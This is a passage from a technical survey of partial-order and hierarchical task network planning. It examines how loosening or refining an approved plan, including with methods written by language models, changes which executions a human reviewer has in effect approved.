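They attribute the modest gain to the competition domains, whose plans need many orderings, so they also built a domain with independent steps. Each step needs one fact of its own, which is true at the start, and supplies one fact for the goal. In this domain, the partial-order monitor's advantage grew exponentially with the number of steps. It can act as long as, for every step, either the fact that step needs or the fact it supplies is true. For ten steps, that covers about 59,000 of the roughly one million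 combinations of facts. The monitor for a fixed sequence also needs the finished steps to come first in its sequence, which leaves about 6,000. However, the partial-order monitor has to store 2ᵏ − 1 conditions for *k* independent steps, which becomes unwieldy beyond about fifteen steps.

In two more of their tests, which sequences a plan allowed mattered more than how many. One test used pairs of steps in which one could restore a fact that the other needed. The initial state already supplied that fact, so a plan could leave each pair unordered. With *k* pairs, the plan had 2*ᵏ* linearizations. During execution, random events made facts false. The partial-order monitor always reached the goal. The fixed sequence's success rate fell towards zero as the plans grew, because its planner had put the restoring step second in every pair. But the linearization that put the restoring step first in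 every pair would have succeeded every time, even as a fixed sequence. The extra freedom protected the agent against a badly chosen order, which a planner that accounted for those events could have avoided.

In the other test, events made facts true, which sometimes let the agent skip ahead. The plan left only one pair of steps unordered, so it had two linearizations and almost no flex. Yet in the largest problem, the partial-order monitor reached the goal in about a quarter of the steps that the fixed sequence needed, because of which pair was left unordered.

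### A harmless change and a dangerous one

All these measures weight every variation equally. Three versions of the database move show what this means for a reviewer. The first adds the constraint C ≺ B, so the agent must create the new database before making the backup. The second is the original plan. The third is the faulty version described earlier, with M ≺ D in place of T ≺ D.

| Version | Flex | Linearizations | Total slack |
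|---|---|---|---|
| C ≺ B added | 0.33 | 6 | 10 |
| Original plan | 0.40 | 12 | 15 |
| T ≺ D replaced by M ≺ D | 0.47 | 24 | 20 |

From each row of the table to the next, one more pair of steps becomes unordered, the number of sequences doubles and the slack grows by five units. The first change lets the agent make the backup before or after it creates an empty database, which is unlikely to matter to anyone. The second lets it delete the original data before testing the copy, and that version scores highest on all three measures.

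## Can an approved sequence be loosened without changing what was approved?

Many plans reach a reviewer as a single sequence, either because a fast planner produced one or because a person wrote the steps down in order. A program can then loosen the sequence into a partial-order plan. If this happens after approval, the executor gets choices that the reviewer never considered. With some methods, the loosened plan may not even permit the approved sequence.

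### Removing orderings or rearranging them

Bäckström defined two ways to change the order of a valid plan. Both keep its steps and must produce another valid plan. A deordering only removes ordering constraints, while a reordering can also add or reverse them.

Deordering a plan removes some of its ordering constraints. Any sequence that satisfied all of them still satisfies the ones that remain, so the deordered plan permits every sequence the original did, and usually others. A reordering may rule out some of the sequences the original permitted.

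His toy-car factory, where one workstation mounts the wheels and another mounts the top, shows the difference. The original plan deals with the wheels first:

| Step | Time units |
|---|---|
| 1. Move the wheels to the wheel station | 1 |
| 2. Pressurize the air container | 5 |
| 3. Inflate the tyres | 4 |
| 4. Move the chassis to the wheel station | 2 |
| 5. Mount the wheels | 4 |
| 6. Move the top to the top station | 1 |
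| 7. Move the chassis to the top station | 2 |
| 8. Mount the top | 7 |
| 9. Move the car to storage | 3 |

Executed one step at a time, the plan takes 29 time units. The best deordering lets steps 1, 2, 4 and 6 start together, which cuts the total to 25. Deordering can't cut it further because steps 2, 3, 5, 7, 8 and 9 must still run one after another. The chassis reaches the wheel station after two units and then waits seven more for the tyres.

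A reordering can send the chassis to the top station first, so that the tyres are ready by the time it needs them. Bäckström gives 16 time units for the best schedule, but the five steps that move or work on the chassis can't overlap, and the durations he lists for them add up to 18, which is probably the right figure. Either way, the reordering saves much more time than the deordering.

The deordered plan permits 56 sequences, including the original, all with the wheels first. The reordered plan permits 140, all with the top first, so the two plans have no sequence in common. If the factory's safety officer had approved the original sequence, workers could still follow it exactly under the deordered plan but not under the reordered one.

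Bäckström calls deordering safe and reordering risky from a scheduler's point of view. A timetable that fits the original plan still works after a deordering, whereas a reordering may rule out every timetable that worked before. A reviewer, however, worries about the added sequences, and 55 of the 56 are new.

Suppose the reviewer approved the sequence B, C, M, T, D, N for the database move. Its best deordering is the same partial-order plan as before, which permits twelve sequences. If the notice was meant to come last, ten of the twelve send it too early.

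### Minimal and minimum

A deordering is minimal if removing any more of its constraints would make the plan invalid. It is minimum if no other deordering has fewer constraints. A minimum reordering has the fewest constraints of any valid plan with the same steps. In all three definitions, constraints include implied orderings as well as written ones.

Minimal and minimum can differ when more than one step can supply what another step needs. Suppose M and N each write an entry in a change log, and a seventh step, L, archives the log, which must contain at least one entry. The approved sequence is B, C, M, N, L, T, D. A program can keep M ≺ L and drop N ≺ L, which leaves 12 of the 21 step pairs ordered, or keep N ≺ L and drop M ≺ L, which leaves 10. Both results are minimal, but only the second is minimum.

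Both plans permit 42 sequences, so the one with fewer constraints gives the executor no more choice here. The sets differ, though. Only the version with N ≺ L lets the agent archive the log before it has copied any data.

A minimal deordering is easy to compute. A program removes one constraint, checks whether the plan is still valid, restores the constraint if it isn't, and repeats this until no more constraints can be removed. Bäckström showed that this takes polynomial time whenever the validity check does, as it does for ordinary actions without conditional effects.

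Minimum deordering and minimum reordering are both NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, and probably none exists. The proof uses a plan whose last step needs a long list of facts, with several earlier steps that each supply some of them. The last step must wait for enough of the earlier steps to cover the list. Minimizing the orderings therefore requires finding the smallest group of steps that covers the list, which is the minimum cover problem, a standard NP-hard problem. Bäckström also showed that, under a widely held assumption about NP problems, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within any constant factor of the minimum.

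Finding the version that runs fastest in parallel is NP-hard too, but finding the fastest deordering is easy for plans that already fix the order of any two steps that can't run at once, as every total-order plan does. A program can keep the orderings between such steps and drop the others, which gives the fastest deordering in which all unordered steps can run together. This method gives the figure of 25 for the toy car. Finding the fastest reordering remains NP-hard even under severe restrictions on the actions, although it can beat the fastest deordering by an arbitrarily large factor.

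### Five ways to loosen a plan

Explanation-based order generalization is the oldest method still in use. A program goes through the sequence and gives each precondition a causal link from the earliest step that supplies the fact, if no step in between undoes it. It then keeps the orderings that these links and the threats to them require, in their original direction, and drops the rest. The result is a deordering, and the method takes about a second per plan.

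The program may not find the best deordering. In the log example, it misses the minimum because it links L to M, the earlier of the two suppliers. It can even miss a minimal deordering. If one step supplies a fact and a later step supplies both that fact and another, the program makes a step that needs both facts wait for both suppliers, although the later one would be enough. An early version of the method picked the latest supplier instead. Bäckström found examples where each rule leaves a constraint that could have been removed.

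Muise, Beck and McIlraith look for a minimum reordering by translating the task into a MaxSAT problem, which has hard conditions that every solution must satisfy and soft conditions that each have a weight. A solver searches for the solution whose satisfied soft conditions have the greatest total weight. Here, the hard conditions ensure that the orderings contain no cycle, every precondition has an earlier supplier, and no threat can fall between the two ends of a causal link. Each possible ordering has a soft condition, which a solution satisfies by leaving that ordering out.

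Each step also has a soft condition for leaving it out, which Noor and Siddiqui weight at the step's cost plus *n*² + 1, where *n* is the number of steps. This is more than the orderings could weigh in total, so an optimal solution never keeps a step that the model shows to be unnecessary. If nobody had made "backup exists" a precondition of M, explanation-based generalization would still keep B in the plan, at any point before the deletion, but the MaxSAT method would remove B.

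In 2020, Waters and colleagues extended the MaxSAT method to let the solver change the objects used in each step as well as the order of the steps. For example, the solver can free the barman's right hand by having him hold the glass in his left. It can't replace one kind of action with another, so it can assign an upward move to a different lift but can't change it to a downward move.

Siddiqui and Haslum introduced block deordering in 2012. It groups steps into blocks. The steps of two separate blocks may not interleave, so the executor has to finish one block before beginning the other. Blocks can contain smaller blocks but can't partly overlap.

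Noor and Siddiqui show with a lift why this removes orderings. The lift starts on the third floor. It must take one passenger from the second floor to the third and another from the first floor to the second. The plan has nine steps:

1. The lift goes down to the second floor.
2. The first passenger boards, the lift goes up to the third floor, the passenger leaves, and the lift returns to the second floor (four steps).
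3. The lift goes down to the first floor, the second passenger boards, the lift goes up to the second floor, and the passenger leaves (four steps).

Explanation-based generalization can't free any pair of steps from its fixed order. For example, the lift's trip down to the first floor undoes the fact "lift on the second floor", which the first passenger needs to board. But each group of four steps starts and ends with the lift on the second floor, so if each group is treated as a block, the two blocks can run in either order. This frees 16 of the 36 pairs and raises flex, the share of unordered pairs, from 0 to 0.44.

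Block substitution goes further by replacing whole blocks. When one block is ordered before another, the program tries to find a replacement for the later block that doesn't need the earlier one. It treats this as a small planning problem, starting from the state that the other preceding steps produce. The goal includes every fact that the old block supplied, along with facts that later steps still need from earlier ones. An ordinary planner looks for solutions that cost no more than the old block. If none of them works, the program tries replacing the earlier block instead. It accepts a replacement only if the new plan is valid, has a higher flex and costs no more than the old plan.

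If a second lift is waiting on the first floor, it can carry the second passenger. Its block has three steps instead of four, and flex rises to 0.54. The first lift then doesn't need to return to the second floor, and a variant of the method removes that move.

### What happens to the approval

None of these papers asks what its method does to an earlier approval. The following table is an inference from their definitions.

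| Method | Can the executor still follow the approved sequence? | What else can change |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation-based generalization | Yes | Nothing |
| MaxSAT reordering | Perhaps not | Steps can disappear |
| MaxSAT reordering with changed objects | Perhaps not | Steps can act on other objects |
| Block deordering | Only if the steps of each block stood together in it | Nothing |
| Block substitution | Not if the program has replaced one of its actions | Actions can appear that the original never contained |

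The first row comes closest to loosening the sequence without changing what was approved. Even there, most of the permitted sequences may be new to the reviewer, but the reviewer has seen every step and every object in those steps.

MaxSAT reordering can exclude an approved sequence simply because another plan fixes the order of fewer pairs of steps. In the toy car example, the best deordering fixes the order of 26 of the 36 pairs, while the reordering with the top first fixes only 22. A solver that minimizes orderings will therefore choose the reordering, which excludes the approved sequence. The solver can also change the objects, because no soft condition favors keeping the original ones. For example, it can move the new database to another eligible server even when this adds no flexibility. Islam and colleagues report that this version can also drop steps, but Noor and Siddiqui say that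 it can't.

Block deordering keeps every step and object but can still exclude the original sequence. Suppose the toy-car plan had moved the chassis to the top station, then delivered the top there, then mounted the top. A program might group moving the chassis and mounting the top into a block and leave the delivery outside it. The delivery must then come before the whole block, so the approved sequence is no longer allowed.

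Substituting one step for another can change what the reviewer approved. Suppose the company has a standby server with a current copy of its data, and the action model includes a step that loads the new database from that server without requiring a backup. If this step costs no more than M, the program can replace M with it. Two orderings disappear (B before the copying and B before the test), and flex rises from 0.40 to 0.53. The reviewer approved a plan in which no data moved until a backup existed. In the new plan, the agent can make the backup after the copying, and a program that also removes unnecessary steps will delete the backup step.

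### The comparison of September 2026

Islam and colleagues ran all five methods on 3,345 plans from 46 competition domains:

| Method | Mean flex | Mean time per plan | Plans solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation-based generalization | 0.247 | 1.06 s | 100% |
| MaxSAT reordering | 0.247 | 29.3 s | 81.4% |
| MaxSAT reordering with changed objects | 0.249 | 58.8 s | 47.8% |
| Block deordering | 0.339 | 44.0 s | 100% |
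| Block substitution | 0.341 | 47.4 s | 100% |

They conclude that changing how steps depend on one another increases flexibility more than minimizing the orderings while keeping the plan's existing dependencies. A method that does not guarantee a minimum outperformed two methods designed to find one.

When a MaxSAT method failed to solve a plan, it was assigned the flex that explanation-based generalization had achieved. This pulls the method's average towards the baseline, most of all for the version with changed objects, which failed on more than half the plans. But the effect is too small to explain why that version gained so much less than block deordering. If failures contribute no gain, its overall gain of 0.002 means an average gain of about 0.004 on the plans it solved, while block deordering gained 0.092 over all plans.

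MaxSAT reordering could also lose flex by removing steps. Noor and Siddiqui note that a more compact plan can have more orderings for its size. An unneeded step can often run at almost any time, so removing it also removes many unordered pairs.

The MaxSAT methods did better in Noor and Siddiqui's own experiment, which used 3,826 plans from 32 domains, allowed up to 30 minutes per plan, and scored failures in the same way. Mean flex was 0.20 for explanation-based generalization, 0.23 for MaxSAT reordering, 0.25 for MaxSAT reordering with changed objects, and 0.32 for block substitution. The version with changed objects solved 54 percent of the plans, so its gain over explanation-based generalization on those plans was about 0.09, and it beat block substitution in 11 domains. It took 17 minutes on average, compared with less than a minute in the experiment by Islam and colleagues. The solver's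 time limit probably accounts for part of the difference in results.

Both MaxSAT methods scale poorly to long plans because they need a separate condition for every ordered triple of steps, to ensure that *a* ≺ *b* and *b* ≺ *c* imply *a* ≺ *c*. A plan with 200 steps has about eight million such conditions, and Noor and Siddiqui found that the encoding typically becomes infeasible for plans longer than that.

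In both experiments, nearly all the gain from block substitution came from grouping steps into blocks. Noor and Siddiqui measured flex after each stage of their program. It rose from 0.200 to 0.213 when the program replaced single steps, to 0.323 when it formed blocks, and to 0.325 when it replaced whole blocks. In the comparison of September 2026, the difference between block deordering and block substitution was 0.002 and not statistically significant. On this evidence, a company that wants only approved actions carried out can do without substitution on most plans, because substitution would introduce unreviewed actions for almost no extra freedom.

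### What a free pair is worth in a block plan

A block plan can combine a high flex with few sequences, because one decision about which block goes first settles many pairs at once.

The smallest case is the four-step plan with the constraints *a* ≺ *b* and *c* ≺ *d*. It has a flex of 0.67 and permits six sequences. If each chain is a block, flex is still 0.67, but the plan permits only two sequences (*a*, *b*, *c*, *d* and *c*, *d*, *a*, *b*). In the lift example, the 16 free pairs allow only two sequences, whereas two chains of four steps that could be interleaved freely would permit 70.

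The gap grows quickly with the size of the plan. Ten unordered blocks of four chained steps permit about 3.6 million sequences, which is enough for most purposes. Ten plain chains of the same length permit about 10³⁴, even though both plans have a flex of 0.92.

A block plan can have a higher flex than a plain one but permit fewer sequences. In the toy car example, each visit to a workstation can be a block of two steps, moving the chassis there and mounting the part. The two visits can then go in either order.

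| Version of the toy-car plan | Free pairs | Flex | Sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best deordering, wheels first | 10 of 36 | 0.28 | 56 |
| Two visits as blocks, either first | 16 of 36 | 0.44 | 30 |

The block plan permits 20 sequences with the top first, all new. But it keeps only 10 of the 56 sequences with the wheels first, because the chassis can no longer arrive at the wheel station while the tyres are being prepared.

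Although mean flex rose from 0.247 to 0.339, executors may have fewer sequences to choose from in some plans. Islam and colleagues didn't count sequences, but counting them would be no harder for block plans than for plain ones. A program can count the orders within each block, count the orders of the surrounding plan with each block treated as a single step, and multiply the results. We won't know which method gives the executor the most choice until someone does this for the same plans, because the comparison ranks the methods only by flex.

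A smaller set of sequences often helps a reviewer. Thirty sequences that differ mainly in which station comes first are easier to think about than 56 that differ in when each part arrives. A reviewer can check that each block works as a unit and then check only the order of the blocks. With the lift, this means checking two round trips from the second floor.

This works only if the executor knows about the blocks. The ordering constraints alone allow many more sequences, and many of those fail. An executor that runs any step whose predecessors are complete could let the first passenger board on the second floor and then start the other block by taking the lift down to the first floor. The first passenger's next step, going up from the second floor, would then fail because the lift is no longer there. A reviewer who approves a block plan has to make sure that the executor receives the ban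 on interleaving as well as the orderings.

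## What is left open when a plan names tasks instead of actions?

A block groups steps that are already in the plan. A plan can also name a task, such as "copy the data", without specifying which steps it consists of. The executions the plan permits then differ in what the agent does as well as when.

Such a plan is usually written as a hierarchical task network, or HTN. Sacerdoti's NOAH and Tate's NONLIN used this approach in the 1970s, but for many years it existed mainly as working programs without a clear theory. Erol, Hendler and Nau (1994) defined it formally in *Complexity Results for HTN Planning*. Several variants have appeared since, and *A Survey on Hierarchical Planning* (Bercher, Alford and Höller, 2019) stresses the need to distinguish them. One difference is whether the executor may add steps of its own, which matters a great deal to a reviewer.

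### Tasks, methods and refinement

Erol and colleagues distinguish three kinds of task. A primitive task is an ordinary action. A goal task is a fact to be made true. A compound task names an activity, and the activity matters as well as its result. Someone who buys a house has achieved the goal of having a house but hasn't carried out the task of building one. A round trip to New York is hard to express as a goal, because the traveller ends up where they started.

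A task network is a set of tasks with constraints on them. The constraints can order the tasks or restrict which objects they use. They can also require a fact to hold immediately before a task, immediately after it, or all the way from the end of one task to the start of another. Constraints can be combined using "and", "or" and "not".

A method gives one way of doing a compound or goal task, in the form of another task network. Refinement replaces the task with the contents of one of its methods. A planner repeats this until only actions remain, then picks an order and a set of objects that satisfy all the constraints.

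The formal definition of a solution follows the same procedure. For a task network *d* and an initial state *I*, let comp(*d*, *I*) be the set of action sequences that put all the tasks of *d* in some order, with a definite object for every variable, so that every action can run and every constraint holds. If *d* still contains a task that isn't an action, this set is empty. Let red(*d*) be the set of networks that result from refining one task of *d* with one method. Then

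sol₁(*d*, *I*) = comp(*d*, *I*)

solₙ₊₁(*d*, *I*) = solₙ(*d*, *I*) ∪ the union of solₙ(*d*′, *I*) for all *d*′ in red(*d*)

A sequence is a solution if and only if it belongs to solₙ for some finite *n*, which means that some finite series of refinements produces it and it can run from the initial state.

The definition doesn't include a goal, so an author who wants a fact to hold at the end has to add a constraint or a goal task that requires it.

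### From twelve executions to sixty

Suppose "copy the data" and "notify the users" are now tasks in the database move, with two methods each:

| Task | Method | Steps, in this order |
|---|---|---|
| M: copy the data | File | M1 exports the data to a file, M2 loads the file |
| M: copy the data | Direct | M3 creates the tables, M4 copies the rows, M5 builds the indexes |
| N: notify the users | Email | N1 sends an email |
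| N: notify the users | Intranet | N2 posts a notice |

The other four steps are still actions, and the ordering constraints are still B ≺ M, C ≺ M, M ≺ T and T ≺ D.

Refinement passes the constraints on M to the steps that replace it. Anything that had to come before M must come before the first of those steps, and anything that had to come after M must come after the last. With the file method, the backup and the new database must be ready before M1, and the test must come after M2.

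With the file method, the plan has seven steps. B and C can go in two orders, and the notice can go in any of seven places, which gives 14 sequences. The direct method adds a step, so the notice can go in any of eight places, which gives 16 sequences. Each of these 30 sequences can use either kind of notice, so the plan permits 60 executions instead of 12.

Flex falls instead, from 0.40 for the original plan to 0.33 with the file method and 0.29 with the direct method, because each method adds steps in a fixed order. It measures only the freedom within one refinement, not the choice between refinements.

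A task's steps have to respect the constraints, but steps of other tasks can come between them. In 12 of the 60 executions, the notice goes out partway through the copying, as in B, C, M1, N1, M2, T, D. A reviewer who pictures "copy the data" as a single event will miss these. Erol and colleagues point out that what a task achieves depends on both the choice of methods and how its steps interleave with those of other tasks. If the plan's author fixes the order of the tasks in every network, no interleaving is possible.

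Facts required by a task pass down in the same way as orderings. If the plan requires "old database online" immediately before M, refinement requires it immediately before M1 or M3 and not later. M4 also reads from the old database, so it needs its own precondition. The requirement beside the task's name can mislead a reader because it looks as if it covers the whole task, but it applies only when the task begins.

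### Methods that contain their own task

A method can contain the task it refines. Suppose "notify the users" has a third method, which is to send an email and then notify the users again. This method adds only one line to the written plan, but the agent can use it any number of times before picking one of the other two. The plan then permits 60 executions with one notice, 256 with two and 816 with three, and infinitely many in total because the number of notices has no limit.

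Erol and colleagues compare methods to the rules of a grammar. A grammar can generate infinitely many sentences because a phrase can contain another phrase of the same kind, and a task can likewise contain another task of the same kind. This lets a hierarchy express things that an ordinary goal can't. Suppose a task is to open access to a server, do some work and close the access, where the work can include the same task on another server. Taken alone, the task has infinitely many refinements, but in all of them the agent closes everything it opened, in reverse order. A reviewer can establish this by reading one method. An infinite set of refinements can therefore be easy to review if the property being checked follows from the form of the methods.

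Erol and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always decide whether an HTN problem has a solution, even if every method contains at most two tasks in a fixed order. Their proof uses two tasks whose methods imitate two grammars. One task writes a letter, the other must match it, and a fact that switches between true and false makes them take turns. A solution exists exactly when the two grammars have a sentence in common, and no algorithm can decide that for every pair of grammars. The proof depends on interleaving the two tasks, and the problem becomes decidable if the tasks in every network, including the initial one, have a fixed order.

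It also becomes decidable if the author can assign each task a level so that its methods contain only lower-level tasks. No task can then contain itself, directly or through others. Erol and colleagues give manufacturing as an example, since a product consists of components that consist of simpler parts. The database move with its original two pairs of methods also meets this condition.

### What a hierarchy rules out

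A hierarchy gives the executor choices but also restricts them. Classical planning accepts any sequence of actions that reaches the goal, whereas HTN planning accepts only sequences that some refinement produces. The next section covers the problem of deciding whether a given sequence meets this condition.

Erol and colleagues illustrate the restriction with someone who wants to be in New York and considers driving but has no licence. A classical planner might schedule driving lessons and a test. A user who finds that absurd can write the driving method so that it applies only when the agent already has a licence. Since no method includes lessons, no refinement of the plan will include them.

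The hierarchy also rules out loading the new database from the standby server in the earlier example. Doing so would reach the goal, but neither method for copying contains that step. Sending both an email and an intranet notice would also reach the goal, but none of the 60 executions permitted by the four methods in the table includes both.

Some variants of HTN planning relax this restriction by letting the planner add actions that no method has produced. *On the Decidability of HTN Planning with Task Insertion* (Geier and Bercher, 2011) shows that this makes it decidable whether a solution exists, even with no limit on the methods. Roughly, the planner can insert the actions it needs directly, so it no longer needs endless recursion to obtain them.

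When insertion is allowed, a reviewer can still read the methods as setting out work that every execution must include, but no longer as listing everything it may include. Driving lessons are possible again, because the planner can insert them before the drive. The database move permits infinitely many executions even without recursive methods, because the agent can insert any number of extra backups.

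The plan's ordering constraints also may not cover inserted steps. The constraint T ≺ D applies only to the step D. Suppose, as in the faulty action model, that deleting a database doesn't require a tested copy. The planner could then insert another deletion right after the copying, run the test, and still carry out D at the end. This satisfies T ≺ D, but the original data are gone before the test. Making a tested copy a precondition of deletion would prevent this, because the precondition applies to every deletion. So would a constraint that "old database online" must hold from the end of B to the start of D, because it applies to every state in between, whichever step produced it.

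### Who makes the open choice

The definition of an HTN solution requires only that some refinement works, while Bäckström's definition of a valid partial-order plan requires that every linearization works. The first standard is enough for a planner that will make all the remaining choices itself, but someone who has to approve the plan and leave the choices to others needs to know whether every refinement works.

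Marthi, Russell and Wolfe developed the planner's point of view in 2007 and called it angelic semantics. They describe a high-level plan by its reachable set, which is all the states its refinements can end in. The plan succeeds if at least one of those states satisfies the goal. The semantics is called angelic because it assumes that whoever chooses among the refinements will act in the planner's interest.

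Computing the exact set of states that a high-level plan can reach could mean working through every refinement, so the planner uses two approximations. The lower one contains only states that some refinement can certainly reach, and the upper one contains every reachable state and perhaps others. If a state in the lower set satisfies the goal, the planner can commit to the plan before refining it. If no state in the upper set does, the planner can discard the plan and all its refinements. Otherwise, it has to refine further. Later work added action costs, so that a planner can also prove that a high-level plan has the lowest cost without refining it into individual actions.

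Under the demonic reading, the choices might go as badly as possible, so every refinement must run to completion in every permitted order, and every possible final state must satisfy the goal.

Suppose the file method in the database move writes the data to a shared drive and leaves the file there, and the goal now also requires that the drive hold no customer data. The 32 executions that copy directly reach the goal, but the 28 that use a file don't. The plan passes the angelic test because a direct copy works, and it fails the demonic test because the agent may use a file.

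A reviewer who doesn't control which method the agent chooses needs the demonic test. An agent that isn't hostile might still prefer the file method because it is faster. The plan would then fail every time, even though a planner had correctly proved that it could succeed.

The failed test also suggests two repairs. Removing the file method leaves 32 executions, all of which work. Keeping the method but adding a third step, which deletes the file after loading, gives 64 executions, and those all work too. The second repair gives the agent more choice than it had at the start. But it doesn't help a reviewer who objects to the file existing even for an hour, because both tests check only the final state.

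Some executions of a plan may never finish, so checking the states in which it can end isn't enough. For example, if the email step looks up the users' addresses in the old database, it can't run in the four of the 60 executions where it comes after the deletion. The other 56 reach the original goal, so every state in the reachable set satisfies that goal, but the plan still fails the demonic test. A list of HTN solutions wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the formal definition of a solution includes only sequences that can run.

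How much this matters depends on how the agent chooses a method. An agent that commits to email at the start will get stuck if it deletes the database before sending the email. An agent that picks a method only when it begins the task can notice that email no longer works and post a notice instead. If email were the only method, that agent would get stuck too, unless it had looked ahead before deleting the database. A reviewer who accepts the plan because the agent will avoid the bad cases is relying on a way of choosing that the plan doesn't require.

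Sometimes the environment also determines part of the execution, for instance when an action can have several outcomes. *Abstraction of Nondeterministic Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2023) examines whether the agent has a strategy, which tells it what to do after each possible outcome. Under certain conditions on how the abstract and detailed descriptions correspond, an agent with a strategy for an abstract program also has one for some refinement of it. This approach treats the agent's choices as angelic (made so that the program succeeds) and the environment's as demonic (the program must succeed whatever they are). That suits the agent, which controls its own choices, but a reviewer controls neither and should treat both as demonic.

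### Preconditions and effects for whole tasks

In the usual HTN formalism, a compound task is only a name. It has no preconditions or effects, so a reviewer who reads "copy the data" can learn what it involves only from its methods. But a program or a person can work out conditions for the task by comparing the methods:

| Copy the data | File method | Direct method | The task as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
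| Needs a backup | Yes | Yes | Always |
| Needs space on the shared drive | Yes | No | Sometimes |
| Results in copied data | Yes | Yes | Always |
| Leaves a file on the shared drive | Yes | No | Sometimes |

Chapman's distinction between what is necessarily true and what is possibly true can be applied to a single task by summarizing it with two lists, one of facts that every successful execution needs at the start and another of facts that at least one execution needs. Researchers have used such summaries for software agents that work from a library of plans.

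A reviewer can use the table to run a cautious version of the demonic test without refining any tasks. They treat everything a task sometimes needs as required, rely only on the results it always has, and count anything it sometimes undoes as a threat. If the plan passes, every refinement works. A plan may fail even though every refinement works, because a combination that appears to cause a problem in the table might never occur in any single method.

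The table is less reliable for the angelic test. If one method leaves a file on the shared drive and another leaves the drive empty, either result is possible, but not both. A planner that assumed both could hold at once would accept a plan that no refinement can carry out. The angelic approach therefore uses sets of whole states, which record which facts can occur together.

The summary has to cover what happens during the task as well as the conditions at its start and end, because other steps can run while the task is in progress. If M1 locked the old database and M2 unlocked it, a list of final effects wouldn't mention the lock. But an email step that needed to read addresses from that database between M1 and M2 would fail.

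### Can an abstract plan always be refined?

A plan that looks sound at the level of tasks may have no workable refinement. For example, a robot may plan to pick up a plate when a spatula blocks every movement that would reach it. If the abstract description leaves out the spatula, the planner cannot detect the problem at that level.

*The Downward Refinement Property* (Bacchus and Yang, 1991) studies hierarchies in which every abstract solution can be refined into a detailed one, provided the problem has a detailed solution. With such a hierarchy, a planner can commit to any abstract solution it finds, because it will never have to return to the abstract level and try another.

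Bacchus and Yang's hierarchies differ from HTNs. They follow ABSTRIPS, an early planner that first ignored the less important preconditions, then considered them level by level, adding steps where needed. In the database move, an abstract plan might ignore disk space. If the agent can always free enough space without disturbing the rest of the plan, any abstract plan can be completed. But if freeing space means deleting last month's backup, which another step needs, some abstract plans can't be completed. Bacchus and Yang gave conditions on the written descriptions that guarantee any abstract plan can be completed, and a program can check these conditions in polynomial time.

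The downward refinement property is useful, but in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, Bacchus and Yang call it a strong requirement that is "not often met in practice". They therefore modelled how the amount of search depends on the probability that an abstract solution can be refined. Even if the solution at each level has an independent 90 percent chance of being refinable, the chance of getting through five levels without backtracking is about 59 percent.

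Angelic semantics avoids the problem by definition, since a high-level plan counts as a solution only if some refinement reaches the goal. *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2024) achieves something similar by requiring a close match between an abstract and a detailed description of the same agent. Each abstract action maps to a small program of detailed actions, and each abstract fact maps to a condition on detailed facts. If the states and moves at the two levels also correspond in the right way, the agent can plan with abstract actions and refine them one at a time without having to undo earlier choices.

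All these guarantees ensure only that some good refinement exists. The database plan with the leftover file can be refined into a solution by choosing the direct method, but the reviewer's problem remains. The guarantees do rule out the case where a reviewer approves an abstract plan and later learns that nobody can carry it out. This is useful to anyone who approves a plan one level at a time, a practice covered later.

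### Methods and choices from language models

Writing methods by hand takes work, and researchers have been trying to use language models for parts of hierarchical planning. For a reviewer, a model that chooses among existing methods is very different from one that supplies new ones.

In *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Meneguzzi, Buchweitz and colleagues (2026) had nine language models write heuristics, which are functions that estimate how promising each unfinished plan is so that a planner can explore the best ones first. They tested the heuristics in an existing planner on seven standard sets of problems, all with totally ordered tasks. A configuration they had fixed in advance solved more problems than either of two established general-purpose heuristics in the same planner. With the best of the generated heuristics, the planner also examined fewer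 unfinished plans on most problems.

They also compared their results with PANDA, a leading HTN planner. They solved about as many problems as PANDA when they took the best result from any of the nine models on each problem. This overstates how well the method would do in practice, since nobody knows beforehand which model's heuristic will do best on a given problem.

A heuristic can change which permitted execution the planner finds, but it can't add one. The planner still builds every plan from the same methods and checks the same constraints, so a bad heuristic wastes time or leaves a problem unsolved. A reviewer who has approved all 60 executions of the database move has no new executions to approve when a language model starts ranking them.

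New methods enlarge the set of executions a plan permits. *Towards a General Framework for HTN Modeling with LLMs* (2025) covers using language models to produce the hierarchical descriptions. If they do this before approval, a reviewer can read the new methods like any others. *ChatHTN* (2025) uses a language model during planning, alternating its approximate planning with ordinary symbolic refinement. *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning* (2025) lets such a system learn methods while in use, so its library can differ from one week to the next.

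If an agent like this refines an approved plan, some of the methods may not exist yet when the reviewer reads the plan, so the reviewer can't count the permitted executions or test every refinement. Approving "copy the data" then means approving whatever a language model later proposes under that name, which could be the load from the standby server.

Constraints on the task itself still apply, because refinement passes them to the steps of any method, including one written later. Since the plan includes B ≺ M, even a load from the standby server must come after the backup. If the backup rule appeared only inside the two original methods, a new method could be written without it.

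The constraint that keeps the old database online from the backup to the deletion also applies to methods that nobody has written yet. It would rule out a new way of copying that deletes the original as it goes, which T ≺ D would allow. But it can only protect a fact that somebody named. If the language model proposed copying the data through an outside company's server, no constraint in this plan would forbid it.

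## How hard is it to check all the executions that a plan permits?

Before approving a plan, a reviewer wants to know whether every execution it permits is acceptable. After the agent has finished, someone may want to check the log to see whether the plan permitted what the agent did. Checking the log is usually easier because it covers only one sequence rather than a whole set, but for some plans it is harder.

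### Checking a fact without listing the sequences

A fact is necessarily true at some point in a plan if it is true there in every completion. Checking every completion would take too long, because their number can grow exponentially with the size of the plan. Chapman found a rule, the modal truth criterion, that determines whether a fact is necessarily true without listing the completions. "Modal" refers to the words "necessarily" and "possibly".

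For plans that leave only the order of steps open, Nebel and Bäckström (1994), in *On the Computational Complexity of Temporal Projection, Planning, and Plan Validation*, use a version with three conditions. Let *I* be the initial state, and let add(*a*) and del(*a*) be the facts that step *a* makes true and false. A fact *p* passes the test for step *s* if:

1. *p* is true at the start, or a step that must come before *s* makes it true: *p* ∈ *I*, or *p* ∈ add(*a*) for some *a* ≺ *s*.
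2. No other step that is unordered with *s* makes *p* false: *p* ∉ del(*a*) whenever *a* ≠ *s* and neither *a* ≺ *s* nor *s* ≺ *a*.
3. If a step that must come before *s* makes *p* false, another step between the two makes it true again: for every *a* ≺ *s* with *p* ∈ del(*a*), there is a step *w* with *a* ≺ *w* ≺ *s* and *p* ∈ add(*w*).

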